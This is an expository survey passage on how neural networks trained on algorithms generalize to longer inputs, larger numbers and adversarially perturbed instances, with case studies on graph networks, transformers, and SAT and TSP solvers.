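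Transformers can fail at unfamiliar distances between tokens even when they have seen every position in training. In *Distance generalization in transformers*, Nevermann and Gros (2026) kept every sequence at 256 tokens, so that no position was new, and varied the delay between a passage and its copy. They trained on delays of 15 to 25 and tested on shorter and longer ones. All the transformers were accurate within the training range and lost accuracy outside it. Those with RoPE, the relative encoding that many large language models use, did worst, and those without any positional encoding did best. The latter can still infer some order because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens.

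A network that writes its answer one symbol at a time must also learn when to stop. In *Adversarial Testing as a Tool for Interpretability*, Zavoral, Variš and Bojar (2024) trained small transformers to copy strings of 31 to 40 letters. On longer strings, the networks usually copied the beginning correctly and then stopped too early. Their score would be close to zero if only perfect copies counted, even though most of the symbols they wrote were correct.

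### Longer lists are also more crowded

A length test can change more than the number of items, even when the network has no positional encodings. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers without such encodings to sort 16 different integers. Every network they analysed reached 100% accuracy at that length. When they removed the second attention layer, some networks still sorted perfectly, while the accuracy of the others dropped to about zero. With both layers in place, the networks that needed the second layer also sorted longer lists almost perfectly, but those that used only the first did not.

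The difference came partly from the gaps between neighbouring numbers. If 16 different integers come from the range 1 to 512, neighbours in the sorted list are about 30 apart on average. With 256 integers from the same range, they are about 2 apart, and with 512 every gap is 1. One-layer networks could not sort consecutive integers, even in short lists. Random training lists almost never consisted of consecutive integers, so this weakness did not affect training accuracy.

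A list of 16 consecutive integers would therefore have revealed the fault without any change in length. The networks that relied on a single attention layer did better on longer lists when the task was to find the minimum, so the two-layer solution is not always better.

### Repeating a learned step

A transformer has a fixed number of attention layers, but many graph networks repeat one learned step as many times as the input requires. Breadth-first search moves one edge further from the source in each round, so it marks a node seven edges away in round seven. A network trained on small graphs may run only five rounds in training and then need 400 on a larger graph.

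Even a small error rate per round can make a failure likely over so many rounds. If each round were correct with probability 99.9%, independently of the others, five rounds would all be correct 99.5% of the time, but 400 rounds only 67%. Longer inputs may also cause systematic errors. A recurrent network carries a *hidden state*, a set of numbers that each step passes to the next, and extra steps can produce values that never occurred in training. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu proposed this explanation in *Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* (2025) and called it the *unexplored states hypothesis*.

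Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi (2026) found a clear case in breadth-first search in *Fitting Every Hint Is Not Enough*. They trained on 6,000 random graphs of 4 to 16 nodes from SALSA-CLRS, a version of CLRS with sparser and larger graphs. Every node was within five steps of the source in 99% of the training graphs, and within eight steps in all of them. The hint at each step was the set of nodes reached so far.

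The network stored a mark for "reached" and a hidden state of 128 numbers for each node. At each step, it took as input both of these for the node and its neighbours, along with whether the node was the source and how many neighbours it had (its *degree*). Breadth-first search needs only the marks, because a node is reached if any neighbour was. The network rounded each mark to 0 or 1 at every step, which stopped small errors in the marks from building up, but it did not round the hidden state, so errors could build up there.

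The researchers trained the network 23 times with different seeds, which changed the starting weights and the order of the examples. They tested it on two kinds of large graph, mazes and chains of clusters, each with 1,024 nodes. The mazes averaged about 403 steps deep, with two neighbours per node. Each chain had 64 clusters of 16 nodes, and every node was joined to all the others in its cluster. The chains averaged 77 steps deep, with about 15 neighbours per node.

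All 23 networks solved every maze. On the chains, 17 were perfect and six marked nodes as reached before the search could have reached them, an error called a *premature flood*. On a typical chain, one network was exact for 15 steps, began marking nodes too early at step 16 and had marked every node by step 17. All six had reproduced every hint at every step on all 6,000 training graphs. Their final sets of reached nodes on the chains were still correct, since every node in a connected graph is eventually reached. The error was in the timing, which matters because the search uses it to identify each node's predecessor.

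### What caused the floods

Depth alone could not be the cause, since the mazes were much deeper than the chains and caused no floods. Chains with clusters of four or eight nodes caused no floods either, although they were about as deep as those with clusters of 16. Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi then changed parts of the trained networks' computation without changing their weights.

The first experiment reset the hidden state to zero every four steps and kept the marks. This repaired five of the six networks, so the hidden state was carrying the error from step to step in those five. The sixth flooded by step five, so the reset had little time to help.

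Next the researchers changed the degree input, which was the number of neighbours divided by eight. It averaged 0.62 in training and exceeded 1.38 for only 1% of nodes, but in the chains it was about 1.9 or more for every node. When they fixed it at 1.0, all six networks became exact. Higher values made the floods start sooner. One network flooded after 48 steps at 1.6, after 16 steps at 1.9 and after 2 steps at 3.0. When they falsely set the input to 1.9 in the mazes, all six networks flooded too.

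A network might instead have learned to count its steps and mark everything after a certain number. To test this, the researchers ran the first steps with a typical degree input of 1.0 and then restored the true, unusual input. One network, which normally flooded at step 16, ran for 32 steps with the typical input. If it had been counting, it should have flooded at step 33, as soon as the true input returned. If only the unusual input moved its state towards a flood, it should have lasted until step 48. It actually flooded at step 40. By a criterion the researchers set in advance, none of the six networks was counting. Three behaved as if the unusual input caused the drift towards a flood, and the other three fell between the two predictions.

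The researchers found several changes to training that removed the floods:

- **No degree input.** All 23 networks trained without it were exact on every test set.
- **A few dense graphs.** Adding 200 chains of eight clusters to the 6,000 training graphs also made every network exact. Shorter chains, no deeper than the original training graphs, stopped the floods too. When the researchers instead added 2,000 long but sparse grids, one network still flooded.
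- **Separate learning at each step.** Normally, an error at one step also changes how the network computes the hidden state at earlier steps. When the researchers blocked this, none of the 23 networks flooded.

The evidence for separate learning is weaker. The difference between six floods and none was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons ($p=0.16$). The researchers also probed three of these networks, and all three did flood when the degree input was raised to 2.2 or more.

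Removing the degree input was also not enough for some designs. The original network averaged the states of each node's neighbours, and an average need not grow with the number of neighbours. When sums replaced the averages, 15 of 23 networks failed on the deep chains even without a degree input. Some flooded, and others marked nodes late or never.

Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi also trained the benchmark's own three models, GIN, PGN and RecGNN, which receive no degree input and combine messages by taking a maximum. Among runs that were accurate on 16-node graphs, three of seven GIN runs and one of ten PGN runs flooded on the chains, but none of eight RecGNN runs did. These floods followed a different pattern, in which each network typically started flooding at the same step in the chains and the mazes (18, 39 and 94 for the GIN runs and 28 for the PGN run). That would fit a network that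 counts its steps, but the researchers did not examine the hidden states, so the cause is unknown.

Most of the benchmark's test graphs are too shallow to reveal these late floods. Its random graphs with 1,600 nodes take about five steps. Only one test set had graphs that all took more than 18 steps, and one GIN run flooded on 199 of the 200 graphs examined from that set. The study covers a single algorithm, so it doesn't show how common such failures are in others.

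### Why one long test set can miss a failure

The number of nodes is a poor predictor of how hard a graph is for these networks. The four test sets below have similar numbers of nodes but differ in depth and density. The last column gives the share of graphs that Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's original network, with its degree input, solved completely, averaged over the 23 training runs.

| Test graphs | Nodes | Average depth in steps | Average neighbours per node | Graphs solved |
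|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random graphs | 800 | 4 | 15 | 23% |
| Delaunay graphs (triangular meshes) | 800 | 17 | 7 | 100% |
| Mazes | 1,024 | 403 | 2 | 100% |
| Chains of 16-node clusters | 1,024 | 77 | 15 | 75% |

The network failed on most of the random graphs because of the number of neighbours each node had. Those graphs are barely deeper than the training graphs, and fixing the degree input at 1.0 made every network exact on them. A researcher who tested only on random graphs might blame the number of nodes instead, and one who tested only on mazes would conclude that the network had learned breadth-first search for graphs of any size.

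Lengthening a list can also change several things at once. Going from 16 to 1,024 numbers in a fixed range spreads attention over more items, adds new positions and larger distances between them, and makes the numbers closer in value. Some of these changes can be separated. Repeating numbers makes a list longer without adding new values. Drawing numbers from a wider range keeps the gaps between them large, but also tests value generalization.

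Changing one property at a time can still miss a failure that occurs only when two properties change together. One of the six flooding networks solved the mazes, which were deep but sparse. In dense chains of 8 and 16 clusters, it also marked at least 95% of nodes at the right step at every distance from the source. It missed that standard only in dense chains of 32 and 64 clusters, where the search had to run longer.

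## Why do larger numbers cause failures?

When a list keeps its length and only its numbers grow, two things can explain a network's failure. The outputs of its feed-forward parts follow straight lines outside the range of their training data, and its softmax attention weights change when every number grows by the same factor. Dispersion and unfamiliar positions can't explain the failure, because the length hasn't changed.

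### Straight lines beyond the training range

Feed-forward layers usually compute weighted sums and pass them through the *ReLU* function, $\mathrm{ReLU}(z)=\max(0,z)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The result is a function made of straight pieces that meet at bends. Training fits the bends to the data, and Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied what happens further out. Take a list $v$ and multiply it by larger and larger numbers $t$. They proved that the output $f$ of a two-layer ReLU network approaches a straight line:

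$$f\big((t+h)v\big)-f(tv)\ \to\ \beta_v\,h \qquad \text{as } t\to\infty.$$

The slope $\beta_v$ depends on the training data and on the direction $v$. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network trained in infinitely small steps. In experiments with ordinary networks of various depths and widths, the outputs became almost perfectly linear just outside the training range.

A sum can survive this. Since 3 + 7 = 10 and 3,000 + 7,000 = 10,000, multiplying the inputs by 1,000 multiplies the answer by 1,000, which is what a straight line does. The maximum bends where two numbers are equal, but it also grows in a straight line when both numbers grow by the same factor. Back de Luca and colleagues give an exact formula for it with four ReLU units:

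$$\max(a,b)=\tfrac12\big[\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)+\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)\big].$$

For 3 and 7, the four units return 10, 0, 0 and 4, and half their sum is 7. For 3,000 and 7,000, they return 10,000, 0, 0 and 4,000, which gives 7,000.

A product is different. Suppose a network has learned to multiply two numbers between 0 and 10, and consider only the cases where the two are equal. At 10 × 10 the answer is 100, and it is rising at a rate of 20 for each unit added to both numbers. If the network continues at that slope, it gives these answers:

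| Both numbers | Network's answer | Correct product |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 100 |
| 11 | 120 | 121 |
| 20 | 300 | 400 |
| 100 | 1,900 | 10,000 |

A different slope would change the errors but not remove them, because no straight line stays close to a parabola. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, ReLU networks failed to extrapolate quadratic functions, square roots and cosines. They extrapolated sums of absolute values, which have the same straight-line property as the maximum, but only with suitable training settings. So a network may fail to learn the right function even when it can represent it.

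The training data matter even when the target is a plain weighted sum. The same researchers proved that a network learns such a sum for numbers of any size if it has enough examples and they cover every direction from the origin. When they restricted some inputs to one sign or fixed them at a constant, the errors outside the training range were much larger. Back de Luca and colleagues used lists of numbers between −2 and 2, which cover every direction. For six of their eleven tasks, Hashemi and colleagues used lists of numbers between 1 and 10. The proof doesn't apply to those tasks because lists of only positive numbers don't cover every direction.

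Graph networks can avoid the problem if their design contains the non-linear step. For shortest paths, a network that takes the minimum over each node's neighbours only has to learn a sum, while one that adds up its messages has to learn a non-linear function. Xu and colleagues found that the design with a minimum did much better on graphs with unseen edge lengths, although its advantage was smaller in-distribution. They therefore proposed a stricter form of algorithmic alignment, in which the steps that the modules learn have to be linear, not just easy to learn. Even multiplication can meet this condition if the design includes logarithms, because $\log(ab)=\log a+\log b$. But someone has to know the task well enough to choose the right operation, or search through many designs to find it.

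### Softmax selection depends on scale

Attention has a different weakness. Suppose an attention head estimates the smaller of two numbers by weighting each number $x$ in proportion to $\exp(-x)$ and taking the average.

| Numbers | Weight on the smaller | Estimated minimum | Error relative to the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.2 | 52% | 0.1475 | 48% |
| 1 and 2 | 73% | 1.27 | 27% |
| 10 and 20 | 99.995% | 10.0005 | 0.005% |

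Softmax depends on the difference between the numbers, which grows from 0.1 to 10 across the rows while their ratio stays the same. The estimate becomes more accurate as the difference grows, but later layers have learned to correct the error at the training scale and still apply that correction. If they learned to subtract 0.27, they turn 10.0005 into 9.73.

A correction that depends on the difference between the numbers can do worse. For two numbers that differ by $g$, the estimate is too high by $g/(1+e^g)$, which rises to about 0.28 and then falls towards zero. If a ReLU layer learned the exact correction for differences up to 1 and extended it in a straight line, it would subtract about 0.92 at a difference of 10. Its answer for 10 and 20 would then be 9.08 instead of 10.

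In ordinary self-attention, the scores can grow faster than the input numbers. The query and the key both come from the input, so if each becomes ten times larger, their dot product becomes a hundred times larger.

Back de Luca and colleagues observed the effect in a transformer they had trained to sort eight numbers between −2 and 2. They gave it the list 1.75, 1.25, 0.75 and so on down to −1.75, and then the same list multiplied by each whole number from 2 to 8. Although the same rearrangement sorts all of these lists, the attention weights changed dramatically as the numbers grew. In the deeper layers, doubling the numbers was enough to cause this.

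### One large number can take all the attention

Sharper attention helps a network find a minimum but harms performance when the answer depends on every item. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to determine whether every number in a sequence was positive. The training sequences had up to 40 numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so nearly all lay between −3 and 3. When a test sequence contained the number 70, the attention layer put almost all its weight on the 70, and the network classified the sequence as all positive.

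They call this *saturation*. If the highest of $n$ scores exceeds every other by at least $\delta$, then its weight is at least

$$\frac{1}{1+(n-1)e^{-\delta}}.$$

The gap one item needs to dominate grows with the length of the list. Naim and colleagues describe a gap of about 4 as enough, which is true of short lists. With that gap, the formula gives the top item 93% in a list of five but only 58% in a list of 40, where reaching 99% takes a gap of about 8.

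In the formula, adding items lowers the top weight and widening the gap raises it, so long inputs flatten attention (dispersion) while large numbers concentrate it (saturation). The two problems need opposite remedies. Adaptive temperature never goes above 1, so it can sharpen attention on a long list but can't spread it out when one number dominates.

Failures on large numbers and failures on long sequences can occur separately. Naim and colleagues' small transformers correctly judged sequences much longer than those in training, provided the numbers were of ordinary size. A fine-tuned LLaMA 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, handled large numbers but not longer sequences.

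Several experiments suggest that attention causes the failure. The small networks could correctly classify the individual numbers in the problem sequences as positive or negative, so they had that information. Networks with only attention layers did about as well as complete transformers and failed in the same way, while networks with only feed-forward layers couldn't learn the tasks. One large number also disrupted a task in which the network had to infer a linear function from examples. When the function was $f(x)=x$ and the first input was 100, a 12-layer network predicted 2.15 for the input 0.78.

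The exponential in softmax may not be the whole cause. Naim and colleagues tried higher temperatures, sparse attention, linear attention and several other replacements, but only their own, *scaled signed averaging* (SSA), brought a consistent improvement. For a positive score $s$, SSA uses a weight proportional to $(1+bs)^p$, where $b$ and $p$ are learned. Suppose two items have scores of 2 and 1, and both scores are multiplied by the same very large number. Softmax would give the first item almost all the weight, while SSA with $p=2$ would give the items about 80% and 20%. Networks with SSA made fewer errors over a wider range of sizes and lengths, but they still struggled when both the inputs and the functions to be inferred were far from the training distribution.

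### Attention weights that ignore the numbers

Back de Luca and colleagues removed the numbers from the calculation of attention weights altogether. In their *positional attention*, queries and keys come only from a matrix $P$ of codes for the positions, so the weights are

$$A=\mathrm{softmax}\big((PW_Q)(PW_K)^\top\big),$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are learned. The numbers in the list still supply the values that the head averages.

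This restriction suits algorithms that compare the same positions whatever the numbers are. To find the minimum of 3, 7, 1, 9, such an algorithm can compare 3 with 7 and 1 with 9, then compare the smaller number from each pair, 3 and 1. Eight numbers need three rounds. A standard transformer can approximate the minimum in one layer, but its error depends on how sharply softmax picks out the smallest number. A positional transformer needs more layers, about $\log_2 n$ for $n$ numbers, but can in principle be exact.

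The main experiments used lists of eight numbers and networks with four layers. One task was sorting. The other four were to compute, at each point in the list, the total, the minimum, the median, or the largest sum of any consecutive stretch so far. The training numbers ranged from −2 to 2, and the tests widened this range by a factor $c$ of up to 10.

Because of the rejection step, at least one of the two random bounds for each test list lay outside the training range. The other bound lies inside the range for a fraction $2/(c+1)$ of the pairs, which is 18% at $c=10$. For these pairs, the list contains only numbers from the training range if all $n$ of them miss the part of the interval outside it. This is likely only when the outer bound is close to the edge of the range, and its overall probability shrinks in proportion to $1/(nc)$. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a result of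 order $1/(nc^2)$, and the pairs with both bounds outside add a smaller amount. For lists of eight, by the researchers' formula, at most 11% of lists at $c=2$ and 0.34% at $c=10$ contain only numbers from the training range.

The table gives the median squared error on three of the tasks, divided by the scale factor. For the last column, the researchers retrained only the matrices that produce the value vectors, making 20 passes through data from the wider range.

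| Task | Attention | Training range | Ten times wider | Ten times wider, after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running total | Positional | 0.0000061 | 0.0013 | 0.000013 |
| | Standard | 0.0000052 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| Running minimum | Positional | 0.000010 | 0.00039 | 0.000022 |
| | Standard | 0.0000017 | 0.14 | 0.040 |
| Sorting | Positional | 0.00012 | 0.00074 | 0.00012 |
| | Standard | 0.00091 | 0.52 | 0.069 |

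Within the training range, the standard transformer was more accurate than the positional transformer on running totals and minima. On the wider range, its errors were about 350 to 830 times as large as the positional transformer's. Retraining that left the query and key matrices unchanged brought the positional transformer back to roughly its original accuracy, but the standard transformer remained far less accurate. This fits the view that the standard transformer's attention weights caused its errors.

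The positional transformer's errors also rose. If every error grew tenfold along with the numbers, the squared errors would grow a hundredfold, or tenfold after dividing by ten. By that standard, the network lost no relative accuracy in sorting, where the divided figure rose sixfold, but it lost some on running totals, where the figure rose more than 200-fold.

Back de Luca and colleagues attribute the advantage to algorithmic alignment, because all five tasks have solutions in which only positions determine which items to combine. A standard transformer would have to learn to ignore the numbers when it computes attention weights and to preserve the position codes through every layer. The researchers call these reasons speculative and leave inspecting the trained weights to later work.

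The straight-line behaviour of ReLU networks suggests a simpler reason. When the attention weights are fixed, each head computes a fixed weighted sum, so for lists of one length the transformer amounts to a large ReLU network. All five tasks suit such a network because multiplying every number in a list by ten also multiplies its totals, minima, medians, sorted entries and largest sums by ten.

Positional attention did badly when the items to combine depended on the input. In the *k-hop induction heads* task, the network finds the previous occurrence of the current letter, moves to the letter after it, and repeats this up to $k$ times, so each lookup depends on the result of the one before. In the sequence c, e, a, c, b, a, one hop from the final *a* leads to the second *c*, and another leads to *e*. With sequences of 30 symbols and up to three hops, standard transformers reached almost zero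 error in-distribution with three layers, while positional transformers needed more layers and more data. A large enough positional transformer could represent the solution, but Back de Luca and colleagues suggest that training has difficulty finding good weights when the connections change with the input.

Both kinds of transformer did poorly in the out-of-distribution version, which replaced the letters *a* to *e* with *f* to *j*. This result is weaker evidence about positional attention, because the input vectors for the new letters were still random and training could only have taught the network not to give those letters as answers.

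### Is value generalization the clearest evidence of a rule?

Hashemi and colleagues claim that value generalization is the clearest evidence that a network has learned a rule. This claim is well founded if the alternative is a lookup table, but weaker if the alternative is a different rule or if the network's design makes a change of scale harmless.

Tang, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Scale-Invariant Graph-related Problem Solving by Iterative Homogeneous Graph Neural Networks*, built such a design on purpose. A function $f$ is *positively homogeneous* if

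$$f(\lambda x)=\lambda f(x) \qquad \text{for every } \lambda>0.$$

The length of a shortest path has this property, because doubling every edge length doubles the path length. A ReLU network has it too if its weighted sums contain no added constants, so Tang and colleagues removed them. Multiplying the input by $\lambda$ then multiplies the network's error by $\lambda$. A network that is 5% off on numbers below 10 is also 5% off on the same numbers multiplied by a million. If the test inputs are just training inputs multiplied by a constant, passing the test provides no information beyond the in-distribution score.

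Hashemi and colleagues' max-plus attention has the same property. It takes the logarithm of its inputs, which turns multiplication by $\lambda$ into the addition of $\log\lambda$. The attention scores depend only on differences, in which $\log\lambda$ cancels, and an exponential at the end restores the factor $\lambda$. The surrounding layers can contain added constants, so the complete network may not scale exactly. Other designs give the network the outcome of each comparison instead of the numbers, so it never has to handle larger numbers.

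A network built to handle changes in scale can also pass a test on larger numbers with the wrong rule. If it had learned "the smallest number above the minimum" instead of "the second entry of the sorted list", multiplying a list without repeats by 1,000 would not expose the mistake, because both rules give the same answer on any such list.

Shifting the range of the test numbers is a different test from multiplying the numbers in a list. Dividing Hashemi and colleagues' test integers, 11 to 21, by 2.1 brings them back into the training range, between 5.2 and 10, but neighbouring integers are then only 0.48 apart, whereas in training they were at least 1 apart. Even a perfectly homogeneous network would have to distinguish finer differences than it did in training. Passing this test would therefore be better evidence that such a network had learned the algorithm than passing a test on multiplied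 lists.

*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization* (Barman, Naim and Asher, 2026) uses the philosopher Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein to argue that success on new numbers doesn't prove a network has learned a rule. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Their answers fit both addition and "quus", which equals $x+y$ when both numbers are below 57 and equals 5 otherwise. Testing numbers up to 1,000 would rule out this version of quus, but not one that departs from addition only above 1,000. The objection applies to every finite test, including tests of length, so it gives no reason to prefer another finite test over larger numbers.

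For a ReLU network, the more likely alternative to the correct rule is a straight line that stays close to it near the training range. Barman and colleagues cite experiments in which small transformers handled a small shift in the numbers but failed sharply on a larger one. The result of a value test therefore depends heavily on how far its numbers are from the training range. The multiplying network in the earlier example would be less than 1% off at 11 × 11, but 81% too low at 100 × 100.

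## What counts as a fair adversarial test of an algorithm?

A picture of a cat still shows a cat after small changes to its pixels, so an image classifier should keep its answer. In a list of numbers, though, a small change can alter the correct answer. If the 1 in 3, 7, 1, 9 becomes a 5, the second smallest number changes from 3 to 5. A network that has learned the task should now return 5 instead of 3.

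Most research on adversarial inputs has dealt with images, and some of its definitions of failure don't suit algorithms. Let $c(x)$ be the correct answer for an input $x$, $h(x)$ the network's answer, and $x'$ the changed input. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) distinguishes the *error-region* definition, under which the network fails if its new answer is wrong ($h(x') \neq c(x')$), from the *prediction-change* definition, under which it fails if its answer changes ($h(x') \neq h(x)$). *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) discusses another, *constant-in-the-ball*, under which the network fails if its new answer differs from the old correct answer ($h(x') \neq c(x)$). The table applies all three to the change from 3, 7, 1, 9 to 3, 7, 5, 9.

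| Definition | Failure if | Exact algorithm (answers 3, then 5) | Network that answers 3 both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-region | $h(x')\neq c(x')$ | passes | fails |
| Prediction-change | $h(x')\neq h(x)$ | fails | passes |
| Constant-in-the-ball | $h(x')\neq c(x)$ | fails | passes |

The definitions agree for images if the classifier was right about the original picture and no allowed change alters what the picture shows. They disagree completely if the limit on changes is loose enough to allow every possible input. As *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* points out, a function that gives every input the same answer then has the lowest constant-in-the-ball risk. Only the error-region definition still gives the correct function the lowest risk, so it is the one to use for algorithms.

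### Known answers, limited changes and a search

A fair adversarial test requires researchers to search for a change to the input that causes an error, rather than pick one at random. They must also limit the size of the change and know the correct answer for the changed input.

For sorting or shortest paths, researchers can find the new answer by rerunning the reference algorithm. This can take too much computation for problems with no known fast exact method, so they may need changes whose effect they can work out in advance. A *label-preserving* change leaves the correct answer the same. For instance, raising the 9 to 10 in the example list leaves 3 as the second smallest number. A *label-tracking* change alters the answer predictably, as when adding 2 to every number raises the second smallest by 2. In word problems for language models, changing a name usually preserves the answer, while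 changing a number usually alters it. Researchers who keep the old answer without checking it may mark a correct response as an error. Hashemi and colleagues, for instance, describe computing the answers for several of their tasks on the clean data, before the perturbation.

The usual limit on size is the one in the definition of adversarial generalization, $\|x'-x\|_p\le\varepsilon$, with $p=1$ for the sum of the changes or $p=\infty$ for the largest. Researchers also use $\ell_0$, which counts the changed entries. Turning the 1 into a 5 has size 4 under $p=1$ and $p=\infty$, but size 1 under $\ell_0$. For images, a small limit is supposed to keep the change invisible and the label intact. An algorithmic test with known answers doesn't need the limit for that purpose, since a correct algorithm should solve the changed problem however far it is from the original. But the limit helps in interpreting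 a failure, because if a network fails on an input very close to one it solved, unfamiliar lengths or much larger numbers are unlikely to be the cause.

The result of an adversarial test can depend on how thoroughly researchers search for errors. Suppose that one in 10,000 of the allowed changes to each list would make a network give a wrong answer. A test with one random change per list would find an error in 0.01% of lists, and the network would look almost perfect. With 100 random changes per list, the figure would still be about 1%. An exhaustive search would find an error in every list, but it is feasible only for small inputs. If each number can go up by 1, go down by 1 or stay the same, a list of eight whole numbers has $3^8=6{,}561$ possibilities, and a list of 120 has about $10^{57}$.

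*Gradient search* uses the network's own derivatives to find harmful changes faster. For each number in the input, the gradient of the loss shows whether raising or lowering it would increase the error. *Projected gradient descent*, the standard method, takes repeated steps in the harmful direction:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\big[x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell\big)\big].$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi$ moves the result back within the limit if it has gone too far. Any error the search finds is real. But the search can stop at a point where no small step makes the network do worse, even when a worse input exists elsewhere, so finding no error doesn't prove that the network is correct within the limit, which only an exhaustive search or a mathematical proof could do.

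### Attacks on satisfiability and travelling-salesman solvers

*Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (Geisler, Sommer and colleagues, 2021) met all three requirements for two famously hard problems. One is *satisfiability* (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to the variables makes a logical formula true. The formula is a list of clauses, such as "$v_1$ or $v_2$ or not $v_3$" and "$v_1$ or $v_3$". The parts of a clause are called literals, and at least one literal in each clause must be true. Making $v_1$ and $v_3$ true and $v_2$ false satisfies both of these clauses.

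The researchers used three kinds of change that preserve the answer:

- **Editing a satisfiable formula.** They started from an assignment that satisfies the formula and added or removed literals, but left every clause with at least one literal that is true under that assignment. The same assignment therefore still works.
- **Deleting from an unsatisfiable formula.** They removed literals but left at least one in each clause. Every deletion removes a way to satisfy a clause, so the formula stays unsatisfiable.
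- **Adding to an unsatisfiable formula.** They kept all the original clauses and added new ones. If no assignment satisfies the original clauses, none can satisfy the longer list.

In the *travelling salesman problem* (TSP), the task is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Here the researchers added cities, which changes the answer but lets them track it. Suppose $P$ and $Q$ are neighbours on the shortest tour, and write $\omega(A,B)$ for the distance between $A$ and $B$. Inserting a new city $Z$ between $P$ and $Q$ gives the new shortest tour if that detour is shorter than the detour between any other pair $A,B$:

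$$\omega(P,Z)+\omega(Z,Q)-\omega(P,Q)<\omega(A,Z)+\omega(Z,B)-\omega(A,B).$$

Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a square with sides of 10. The shortest tour follows the sides and has length 40. Adding a city 1 unit inside the midpoint of the bottom side creates a detour of about 0.2 if the tour visits it between the two bottom corners. The next smallest detour, between two opposite corners, is about 1.25. Any tour of the five cities visits the new one between two of the others, so removing it shortens the tour by at least 0.2 and leaves a tour of the original four, which can't be shorter than 40. The new shortest tour therefore has length 40.2, and we know this without solving the problem again.

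Geisler and colleagues used gradient search to attack three graph neural networks. NeuroSAT predicts whether a formula is satisfiable, DTSP predicts whether there is a tour within a given length, and ConvTSP predicts which connections belong to the shortest tour. A literal is either in a clause or not, so for NeuroSAT they let its presence take any value between 0 and 1 during the search and then sampled a discrete change.

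NeuroSAT, trained on formulas with 10 to 40 variables, had an accuracy of 79% on satisfiable formulas. Randomly changing 5% of the literals reduced this to 74%, but a single gradient step with the same limit reduced it to 26%, and longer searches reduced it to below 20%. Changing even 0.2% of the literals brought it below 50%. At the 5% limit, matching the effect of the gradient search took an average of 9,532 random changes per formula. The researchers stopped counting at 20,000, so the true average could be higher.

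Unsatisfiable formulas were harder to attack, and deleting literals fooled NeuroSAT in about 30% of cases. They were harder possibly because the network outputs "satisfiable" only when it finds a solution, and an unsatisfiable formula has none.

The difficulty of the changed formulas was largely specific to NeuroSAT. Two conventional solvers, Glucose and MiniSAT, solved the changed unsatisfiable formulas faster than the originals. On the changed satisfiable formulas, Glucose took about as long as before and MiniSAT took somewhat longer.

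Adding five cities had a similar effect on the TSP networks. When a tour within the required length existed, DTSP usually classified the problem as having none. ConvTSP's tours became more than 2% longer than the shortest ones. For comparison, a simple rule called farthest insertion finds tours within 2.3% of the shortest length on unchanged problems.

### What adversarial training repaired

In *adversarial training*, researchers add the changed inputs, with their correct answers, to the training examples. Geisler and colleagues trained NeuroSAT for ten more passes through the data with 5% of the formulas changed. For comparison, they trained another copy on 10% more ordinary data. The table gives the accuracy on satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas together.

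| Test formulas | Ordinary training | More ordinary data | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–40 variables | 89.1% | 89.1% | 89.6% |
| 10–40 variables, attacked | 50.0% | 49.6% | 54.0% |
| 50–100 variables | 81.1% | 81.2% | 82.7% |
| 50–100 variables, attacked | 39.4% | 37.9% | 44.4% |
| 100–300 variables | 64.4% | 65.3% | 67.0% |

Training NeuroSAT against small changes raised its accuracy under attack by only four or five points, so most of the damage remained. It also slightly raised accuracy on larger formulas, which is a length test. Training against larger changes made NeuroSAT worse, and the researchers suspect that the network is not expressive enough to learn from them.

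Studies of image classifiers have often found that making them more robust reduces their accuracy on ordinary inputs. Geisler and colleagues showed that this trade-off isn't necessary when the changed inputs are labeled with correct answers, because a perfect solver makes no errors on either kind of input. But their argument doesn't guarantee that training will find such a solver.

Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained POMO, a network that builds a tour one city at a time, on 100 cities and then attacked it in *Collaboration! Towards Robust Neural Methods for Routing Problems*. The table shows how much longer each version's tours were than the shortest ones, under new attacks made against that version after training.

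| Version of POMO | 100 cities | 100 cities, attacked | 200 cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.14% | 35.80% | 1.66% |
| Adversarial training | 0.37% | 0.33% | 2.67% |
| Adversarial training, best of three networks | 0.26% | 0.24% | 2.36% |
| Collaborative training, best of three networks | 0.12% | 0.22% | 1.38% |

Adversarial training removed nearly all the damage from this attack but made the tours worse on ordinary maps and on maps with more cities. A network can therefore improve on an adversarial test while getting worse on a length test. Zhou and colleagues attribute this tradeoff to the network's limited capacity. Their collaborative method trains three copies of the network, uses an additional network to choose which training problems each copy learns from, and takes the best of the three tours as the answer. It did better than the original POMO in every column of the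 results table but used about three times as much computation per problem.

The 35.8% is hard to compare with the NeuroSAT results because the attack by Zhou and colleagues sets no explicit limit on how far cities end up from where they started. It moves cities along the gradient and then rescales the map. Zhou and colleagues argue that an "imperceptible" change is not a realistic goal in routing, because moving a few cities can change the best tour substantially. Their attack shows that POMO fails on some 100-city maps, but not how close those maps are to ones it can solve.

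### One-sided guarantees and approximate references

Researchers can test a solver without knowing the exact answer to a modified problem if they know that the modification can only raise or only lower that answer. Lu, Li and colleagues (2022) did this in *A General Framework for Evaluating Robustness of Combinatorial Optimization Solvers on Graphs*, for a version of the TSP in which the distance from $A$ to $B$ can differ from the distance back. They halved some of the distances. This can't lengthen any tour, so the shortest tour can't get longer either. If a solver returns a longer tour than it did before the change, its error must have grown.

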